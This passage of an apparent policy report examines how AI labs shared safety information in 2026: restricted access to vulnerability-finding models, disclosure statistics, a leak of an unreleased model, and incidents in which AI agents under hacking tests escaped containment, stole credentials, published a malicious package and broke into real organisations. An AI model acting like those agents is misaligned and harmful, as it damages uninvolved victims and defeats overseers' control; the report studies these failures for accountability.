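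Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could require labs to prove they had fixed the flaws they were warned about, but the labs would again be overseeing themselves.

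## Early access to cyber-capable models for selected companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other that a model has a dangerous ability, but the warning doesn't let them test the model. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let selected organisations test models that are so good at finding software flaws that the labs judged an unrestricted release too risky. The labs gave these models first to organisations that could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Outside experts have confirmed thousands of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, but software maintainers have repaired only a small share of those Anthropic reported to them.

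### How the labs choose participants

Anthropic announced its programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

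The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

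OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, takes applications from organisations and individuals. Anthropic has also had a tiered application system (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026) since October 2026. Glasswing members are moving to its top tier.

| Tier | Intended users | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, independent researchers | Identity check and basic account security |
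| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | Up to 75 users, background checks, evidence of expertise |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 users, review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Most defenders | Identity check and monitoring; general models with fewer blocks |
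| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Researchers who develop attacks with permission | Identity check and monitoring; specialised cyber models |

OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue access tiers differ widely in how much they help with advanced cyber techniques. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests of the company's models on requests for these techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95% of the requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2% with Daybreak Blue access and 1.5% without it.

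OpenAI also staged the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its full cyber abilities at first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. Everyone else would get a version that refuses to use those abilities.

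Anthropic now similarly offers Claude Fable to the public and Claude Mythos to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the latest versions are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone who bypassed Fable's safeguards could therefore get some of what Anthropic reserves for its partners.

### What participants have to report

Anthropic publicly asked little of Glasswing's members. Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and the launch announcement did not require them to report flaws to Anthropic. This is understandable, since a bank would not want to give a supplier a list of unrepaired flaws in its systems. Anthropic made a firmer promise to report publicly within 90 days, and it published its first results after 45.

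Anthropic can learn a lot from how partners use the model. By default, it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. A partner's requests could reveal which systems it is worried about, so Anthropic may learn more about the partner's weaknesses than the partner learns about Anthropic's.

Under the October terms, approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. The US government can also interrupt access, as it did with Mythos 5 through export controls.

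OpenAI requires Daybreak customers to make legal attestations about their use, and since September it has required individual accounts to use hardware security keys. It also meets regularly with utilities, local governments and community banks. Participants in the second utility meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The meetings resemble the stakeholder meetings OpenAI promised in 2024, except that participants with Daybreak access can try the models between meetings and bring back their own results.

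### From a suspected flaw to a published fix

Glasswing partners mostly search their own software and repair it themselves. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Those findings go through roughly these steps:

1. Claude scans a project and lists possible vulnerabilities.
2. One of six outside security firms that Anthropic has engaged tries to reproduce each one and rates how serious it is.
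3. The firm or Anthropic sends the maintainers a report. Anthropic sends some findings directly, without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them.
4. The maintainers write and release a fix, called a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the technical details, usually after waiting to give users time to install the patch.

Maintainers have had 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic may publish it. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* policy cuts the deadline to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon have models that can find the same flaws. But publishing a flaw before there is a patch also helps attackers, and many maintainers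 are already behind on patches.

Anthropic lists its findings in a public ledger before it can publish the details. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. Changing one word of the text would change the code, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten them. But the hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it on the listed date, which comes from the company's own records.

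### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

The best public figures cover open-source software. The 22 May figures come from Anthropic's first update and its disclosure dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The 2 November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
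|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first row counts possible flaws that Claude flagged, and the November figure includes those flagged by models other than Mythos Preview. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 6,009 of them, or 94%, to be real. That is strong evidence that Claude finds real bugs, though Anthropic chose the firms, and their count includes bugs that someone else had already reported or that maintainers didn't think worth fixing.

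Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after this review. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The two figures differ by more than 4,000, although some of those bugs may have been duplicates. Anthropic and its contractors may therefore know about thousands of flaws that maintainers have not been told about. The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers, so nearly two-thirds of all reports had not passed the independent check.

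Less detail is available about the partners' own software. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but it gave neither a full breakdown nor the total number repaired. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is more convincing than Cloudflare's because it counts repairs by the software's owner. The two Firefox results aren't a clean comparison of the models, though, because the code was different and Mozilla may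 have searched harder the second time.

Anthropic also said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only patched bugs, which are likely to be the easy ones, so the typical bug will take longer.

Outsiders have found problems with Anthropic's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information. The dashboard then listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

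Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This argument is weak, because the 245 withdrawals were about 9% of the ledger's entries, roughly what Anthropic's claim implies, and the low number of fixes could mean that repairs are slow. His other example, the widely used open-source project curl, is better. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but Stenberg knows the code and Anthropic didn't pay him to check it.

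The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, as the Forum does with its jailbreaks, but that can't explain why the dashboard and the ledger disagreed.

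OpenAI has published less that outsiders can check. In August, it said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Google fixed and catalogued one of them, a high-severity flaw. OpenAI also claimed to have found more than 400 vulnerabilities in "a popular operating system kernel", but didn't name the kernel.

Press accounts of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux and that the owners had patched them all. It also cites a TechCrunch report of 948 "potential issues" for which OpenAI had prepared patches, at a cost of $1.2 million. If TechCrunch's account is correct, the achievement is much smaller, because a prepared patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept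 it and users install it.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI tools. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. This helps the maintainers but leaves more known flaws unfixed.

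Money could help, depending on what it pays for. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for its model and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Credits can pay for Claude to draft a patch, but a volunteer still has to decide whether it is safe to put into software that millions of people use.

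In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits remove duplicate vulnerability reports, reassess severity and write patches with the maintainers of participating projects. More than 30 projects, including curl, had agreed to take part, according to TestingCatalog. If a shortage of engineers is limiting repairs, paying for engineers will probably lead to more repairs than paying for another scan.

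### Organisations left out

Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had such access through Glasswing in June. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Restricted access still protects some of the organisations left out. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital gets the patch without using Mythos. But the hospital has to install it, and nobody in the programme is checking the hospital's own custom software. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and capable models help them exploit it faster. Well-staffed companies that patch within hours will therefore gain more than a hospital that takes a month.

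The labs' choices also affect competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access gave them a head start over rivals that Anthropic did not choose. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, could protect their own software early and sell Mythos Preview to other participants through their cloud platforms. There is a good safety reason to include Amazon and Google, because so much of the world depends on their software. The objection that early access is unfair to competitors is stronger for the security vendors, whose competitors also protect many customers.

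OpenAI tried to answer this objection in September by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity providers, local governments, smaller banks and others with few resources. It said Daybreak already had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The $1 billion consists largely of OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs the company less than that. Fortune reported that OpenAI also sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue. A utility that comes to depend on subsidised access may later become a paying customer.

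Organisations with access have complaints too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. By November, some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models with the safeguards removed.

### The leak of Mythos Preview

Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, members of a private group on the chat service Discord were regularly using Mythos Preview without permission, Bloomberg reported on 21 April. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess the model's location (Fortune, 2026). The group had reportedly not used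 the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence the access had gone beyond those systems or affected its own core systems. The live demonstration is strong evidence that the leak was real, although Anthropic's statement didn't fully confirm it. The statement's wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic first heard of the leak from Bloomberg. If so, it had missed about two weeks of use of a model it considered too dangerous to release.

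The leak came through Anthropic's own contractor rather than a Glasswing partner, so it isn't direct evidence that partners are careless. It does show that a lab has to count its suppliers as well as its partners when it works out how many places a model could leak from. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

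1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Letting in more organisations protects more of them but makes a leak more likely.

Weaker access reduces the damage from a leak, which is a good reason for tiers. Anthropic's caps on users and weekly replacement of access keys should also help. In August, Anthropic announced another approach, which is to put Mythos inside security products that return only a result, such as a suggested patch. A customer of such a product can't ask the model to write an attack, and neither, in principle, can someone who steals the customer's password.

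### What a partner can test for itself

With access to the model, the engineer in the hypothetical monthly call could have rerun the lab's tests herself and given the model more time. Mozilla and Cloudflare had that kind of access to Mythos Preview. Because they knew their own code, they could judge whether the flaws it found were real without relying on Anthropic's description.

A partner can confirm a lab's claim that its model can find serious flaws once the model finds one in the partner's own software. Claims that a model won't do something are much harder to check, because a small number of tests can't settle them. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in tests designed to tempt it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of them. This behaviour matters a great deal after the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations. A Daybreak customer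 might notice if Astra strayed outside an assigned task, but a month without trouble would be weak evidence against a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

The terms of access narrow the tests further. Permission to search its own software for flaws doesn't allow a bank to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The bank also has no right to delay the model's release if it finds something alarming.

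The public learns about partners' tests largely through the labs. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber quoted an executive at SpecterOps, a security company, who said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not managed in weeks. He may well be right, but OpenAI chose the quotation, and a customer with a less favorable result would have had to publish it elsewhere.

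## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who was told

In 2026, during tests of the models' hacking abilities, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to be targets. These organisations needed to know so they could replace stolen passwords and work out what the agents had copied. Other labs needed to know because their own agents might have done the same. OpenAI told Hugging Face, its main victim, on the day it traced the attack to its own agents, and Anthropic contacted its victims within three days of finding them. But Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had gone public. The break-ins it then found dated back to April, and its first review missed one from January.

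### How long the warnings took

Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-source models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the company's first three cases. The late-July dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular, the company that ran those tests, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

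| Event | When the lab knew | When the affected party was told | When the public was told | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already found the attack | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still not reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
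| OpenAI model enters a website during an Irregular test | 29 July | – | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta model enters an outside service during an Irregular test | Late July | – | 5 August | The Information |
| Google model enters three companies during an Irregular test, May | Late July | – | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic model takes credentials from outside systems, January | – | – | By 10 September | Anthropic |
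| Agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | – | 10 September | – | – |

Where the dates are known, finding a break-in took much longer than reporting it. Anthropic found its three cases at least 85 days after the first of them and contacted the organisations three days later. OpenAI took nine days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face to realise what had happened. A rule requiring labs to warn victims within 72 hours of discovery would have made little difference in either case.

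Anthropic found its cases on a Friday and made contact on the Monday, and even three days can matter to a victim. In the most serious case, Claude had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, so that company might well have preferred to be told on the Saturday. But Anthropic had already stopped the tests, and it had to be sure which companies its models had attacked. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

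Anthropic's count of three organisations also leaves out some of the people affected. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Anthropic counts among the three. Anthropic informed the PyPI team, but its post doesn't mention any attempt to reach the owners of the other 14 systems, who may have been hard to identify.

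In the Medicare case, an agent entered a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it 84 days later. The 84-day total doesn't separate the time it took to discover the break-in from any time spent deciding whether to report it. Better monitoring would lead to faster discovery, but only a duty to report would shorten a delay in deciding.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes

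When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached its data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity linked to one of its hacking tests. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an internal OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair, because OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking for a precaution that Hugging Face had already taken.

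Each company therefore had part of the evidence, and neither could complete the picture alone. The first call, on 17 July, might have settled the matter if OpenAI had asked whether anything in the attack pointed to its own systems. People at OpenAI had seen enough by then to make that a reasonable question:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
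- On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to a hacking test, but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator's rights over Artifactory, a service that supplies the agents with software packages. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time. Even if OpenAI had held a stakeholder meeting in early July and its managers had been completely honest, Microsoft would probably not have heard about the board there.

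OpenAI did send one private warning during this period. On 6 July it told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about a flaw the agents had exploited. This was the right thing to do, and it gave JFrog a chance to protect other customers. But another AI lab would have benefited more from a warning that agents under test were finding such flaws and using them to escape.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents also reached the environments of companies other than Hugging Face. They stored stolen material in an account on a service run by a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and they took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised, so OpenAI had evidently been in touch with Modal by late August. OpenAI's description of these cases gives no date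 for telling either account's owner.

On 26 May, before the July attack, agents in unrelated research found access tokens that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to write to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected. In its account of the May episode, OpenAI doesn't say whether or when it told Hugging Face or the six users.

Outsiders had to wait for most of these details. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had promised a technical report "for everyone" but set no date. OpenAI gave a partial account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the report on 26 August, 36 days after it first acknowledged its role.

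On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI risks. They had much better access than outsiders normally get, but they were there to study how the agents behaved. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) confirms in a summary of the same title. That excludes the missed warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI told Hugging Face afterwards. The dates for both therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's word, although Hugging Face would be well placed to contradict some of them.

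Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company also told its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures to contain its agents. The committee can halt a release, but it has to know about such failures to respond to them. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, which began after the attack had become public.

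### What made other labs search their records

Anthropic has said that OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July led it to search its own records. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It then encouraged other labs to search their records too.

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July because they had happened in or through test environments that Irregular ran. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to a company spokesman's statement quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google learned of its case during the same round of private warnings, if Irregular's dates are right.

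A public announcement can prompt any lab that reads it to search its records, including labs that nobody thought to warn. Private warnings are useful because they can tell a particular lab where to look, and these incidents were very rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a break-in. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. If Irregular told OpenAI which test had gone wrong, OpenAI could skip almost all of its other records.

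The risk is that a lab stops searching once it has checked the place it was warned about. Anthropic's first review was broad, but it missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken credentials from other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic found it only after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to a personal blog post, *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the incident about eight months after it happened. By then one of its researchers had resigned over safety, though the order of events doesn't prove that the resignation and the disclosure were connected.

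An earlier private warning could have helped. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. By then, the first break-ins by Anthropic's agents had already happened, and those by Google's were happening or about to. If OpenAI had told the other labs then, Anthropic might have started its search eight weeks sooner. OpenAI couldn't have given much detail because it hadn't yet worked out what its agents were doing, but a suggestion to check whether test agents could reach the internet would have been enough.

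METR (2026) also searched its records, and reported in a post on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. It promised a fuller update but didn't say whether a private warning or the news had prompted the scan.

In a separate incident, a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, notified a lab. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test and contained the activity within about an hour. It had deliberately given the models internet access, but they went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August that two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, according to a post the next day by OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 was also involved.

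The institute took six days to tell OpenAI, whereas Irregular took two after hearing from Anthropic. But the institute was much more open with the public. Its report named the models and gave the number of events and the times it detected them. The institute also told the people and platforms affected, and concluded that no harm had occurred.

### What Irregular knew and whom it told

Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack and makes its money from the labs. Irregular (2025) named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners when it announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that it was also a customer. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026) reported that Irregular's website also listed Google, six weeks before Google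 admitted it had been affected.

Irregular seems to have learned of the problem from Anthropic. Anthropic says neither company knew that the test machines had internet access until Anthropic's review. Irregular says it acted after working with one of its customers, which is consistent with Anthropic's account. Irregular might have found the break-ins earlier by reading its logs, but it argues that this was hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of intended attacks. By its own count, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

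Irregular warned its customers quickly once it knew about the problem, but it was much less forthcoming with everyone else. In early August a reporter asked whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and could not go into further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had told all the affected labs in late July. If so, it already knew that Google was affected when it declined to answer.

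Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. In the opening summary, Irregular says it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until 18 September. Further down, Irregular says only that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. A reader who stopped after the summary would have concluded that every affected lab had come forward.

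Irregular's post also traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. Models from several labs attacked the real company. Anthropic, however, says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The companies may be counting differently, since Irregular mainly discusses the shared-name case. But if Irregular's private warnings described one faulty scenario, as its public post does, a lab could have searched its records for that scenario and missed the others.

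Security experts criticized Irregular's postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the post gives no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the post contained no dates and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also argued that several incidents with the same cause are still several incidents. He is right on this point, and it matters to the victims because each has its own passwords to change.

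Irregular wrote in its post that it ensured the affected third parties were notified. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified them. That part of the criticism seems mistaken, though Irregular may have added the statement later. The post gives no dates and doesn't specify who contacted whom.

A tester in Irregular's position has a strong reason to warn its customers and a much weaker one to inform the public. Irregular's customers compete with each other, and each would expect its own test results to stay confidential. If Irregular had named Google in August, other labs might have hesitated to hire it. The companies that the models broke into paid Irregular nothing and had probably never heard of it.

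OpenAI seems to have known more than it published. On 4 August, when only Anthropic had come forward, it wrote that Irregular had "communicated about related incidents involving other labs", in the plural. Meta's case became public the next day, after The Information reported it. So at least some labs may have known about each other's incidents before the public did.

### Google's decision not to announce

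Google confirmed the break-ins by its Gemini model only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the labs. In one case, Gemini guessed a password and got into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in public online repositories.

In its defence, Google said it had notified the authorities, and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said it had "ensured the three entities were made aware". She also said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. Google thought it did not have to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

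This argument has some merit. The three companies could change their passwords without a public announcement. Anthropic had already publicly described the faulty test environment on 30 July, so other labs knew what to look for, and a fourth announcement would have done little to help them search.

But only the last safety checks worked. The barrier that should have kept Gemini off the internet failed, and Gemini entered three companies' systems before it stopped. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic still reported that case. Without knowing about Google's case, the public would have thought that Irregular's tests had affected three labs rather than four, and would have had a better impression of how well labs and testers contain their agents.

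Google's silence also shows that private notice does little for the public. Google and Irregular knew about the break-ins by August, and the three companies and the authorities also learned of them at some point. None of them published anything, though the victims may have had good reasons to avoid publicity. A newspaper was the first to report the break-ins.

### What Microsoft, investors and the Forum heard

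The labs' published accounts don't show that Microsoft, other investors or the Frontier Model Forum received an early warning about any of these incidents. In its account of the response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI names its outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, but not Microsoft, Thrive, Khosla Ventures or the Forum. Anthropic's post of 30 July doesn't mention the Forum or the company's investors Amazon and Google.

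This doesn't prove that nobody told them. Microsoft has a contractual right to some information from OpenAI, and the companies keep the details secret. A call from Altman to Microsoft on 20 July would have left no public trace. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to tell few people before it had fixed the flaws, because news of them could have helped other attackers.

The evidence about the Forum is somewhat stronger, and it suggests that no warning about escaping agents came through the Forum before 21 July. All four labs are members, and the Forum's agreement would easily have covered such a warning. Yet Anthropic says a public announcement prompted its review, and Meta says it was informed by Irregular. If Anthropic had received an earlier warning through the Forum, it would have had good reason to start its review sooner and little reason not to mention the warning.

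Fortune reported that AI executives were also publicly asking OpenAI for more details three days after its announcement. Some may have worked for companies outside the Forum, so this is weak evidence about what members were telling each other. But it suggests that private channels were not giving the industry as much information as it wanted.

In August OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators, other labs and "other groups" to discuss how to run dangerous tests safely. It didn't mention the Forum, whose members are AI companies. A discussion held only there would have left out Irregular and the UK institute, which had run the tests.

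### What the labs changed about giving notice

OpenAI's most specific changes concern warnings inside the company. It is extending a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the staff on call can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they had chosen not to do on 27 June.

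OpenAI's plans for telling outsiders are vaguer. A new protocol will specify who at OpenAI decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". As OpenAI describes it, the protocol sets no deadline for those notifications and doesn't cover warnings to other labs. European reporting rules may not fill the gap, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, because they may not apply to the internal research model that carried out most of the breach.

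OpenAI also said it would agree on clearer procedures with outside testers for reporting incidents. Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and to check its vendors more rigorously, which should shorten what was the longest delay in its case. At the end of August, it was still planning an independent review of the incidents by METR, with access to all the transcripts. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

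Irregular called for clearer ways for organisations to share information after an incident. It suggested that they agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which are the best evidence of what an agent did but can contain a victim's passwords. It promised a paper on good practice for the whole industry but set no publication date.

Labs could put firmer rules into their contracts with testers without waiting for that paper. A contract could give the tester one day to warn every client that ran a faulty test, and require it to publish the number of break-ins once it has fixed the fault. Irregular came close to meeting the first requirement in July. Publishing the number would have revealed that there were more cases than the labs had announced, even without naming Google.

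The contract should also specify who contacts the victim. Irregular said it "ensured" that the affected parties were notified, and Google said it "ensured" that its three companies were made aware, but these statements don't show which of the two contacted the victims.

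## Confidential safety exchange in cybersecurity, nuclear power and aviation

AI labs have exchanged safety information privately for only a few years and publish little about the results. Cybersecurity firms, nuclear utilities and airlines have done it for decades. Government auditors have examined some of their channels, and confidential letters and recordings became public after a few failures. Experts in these industries have often spotted dangers early through private channels, but have had much more trouble getting anyone to act on them.

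### Automated warnings about cyberattacks

Companies in many US industries share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, usually one for each sector. Banks set theirs up in 1999. If a bank receives an email with a malicious attachment, it can send the centre the sender's address and a code that identifies the file. The centre can pass these on without naming the bank, so other banks can block the same email.

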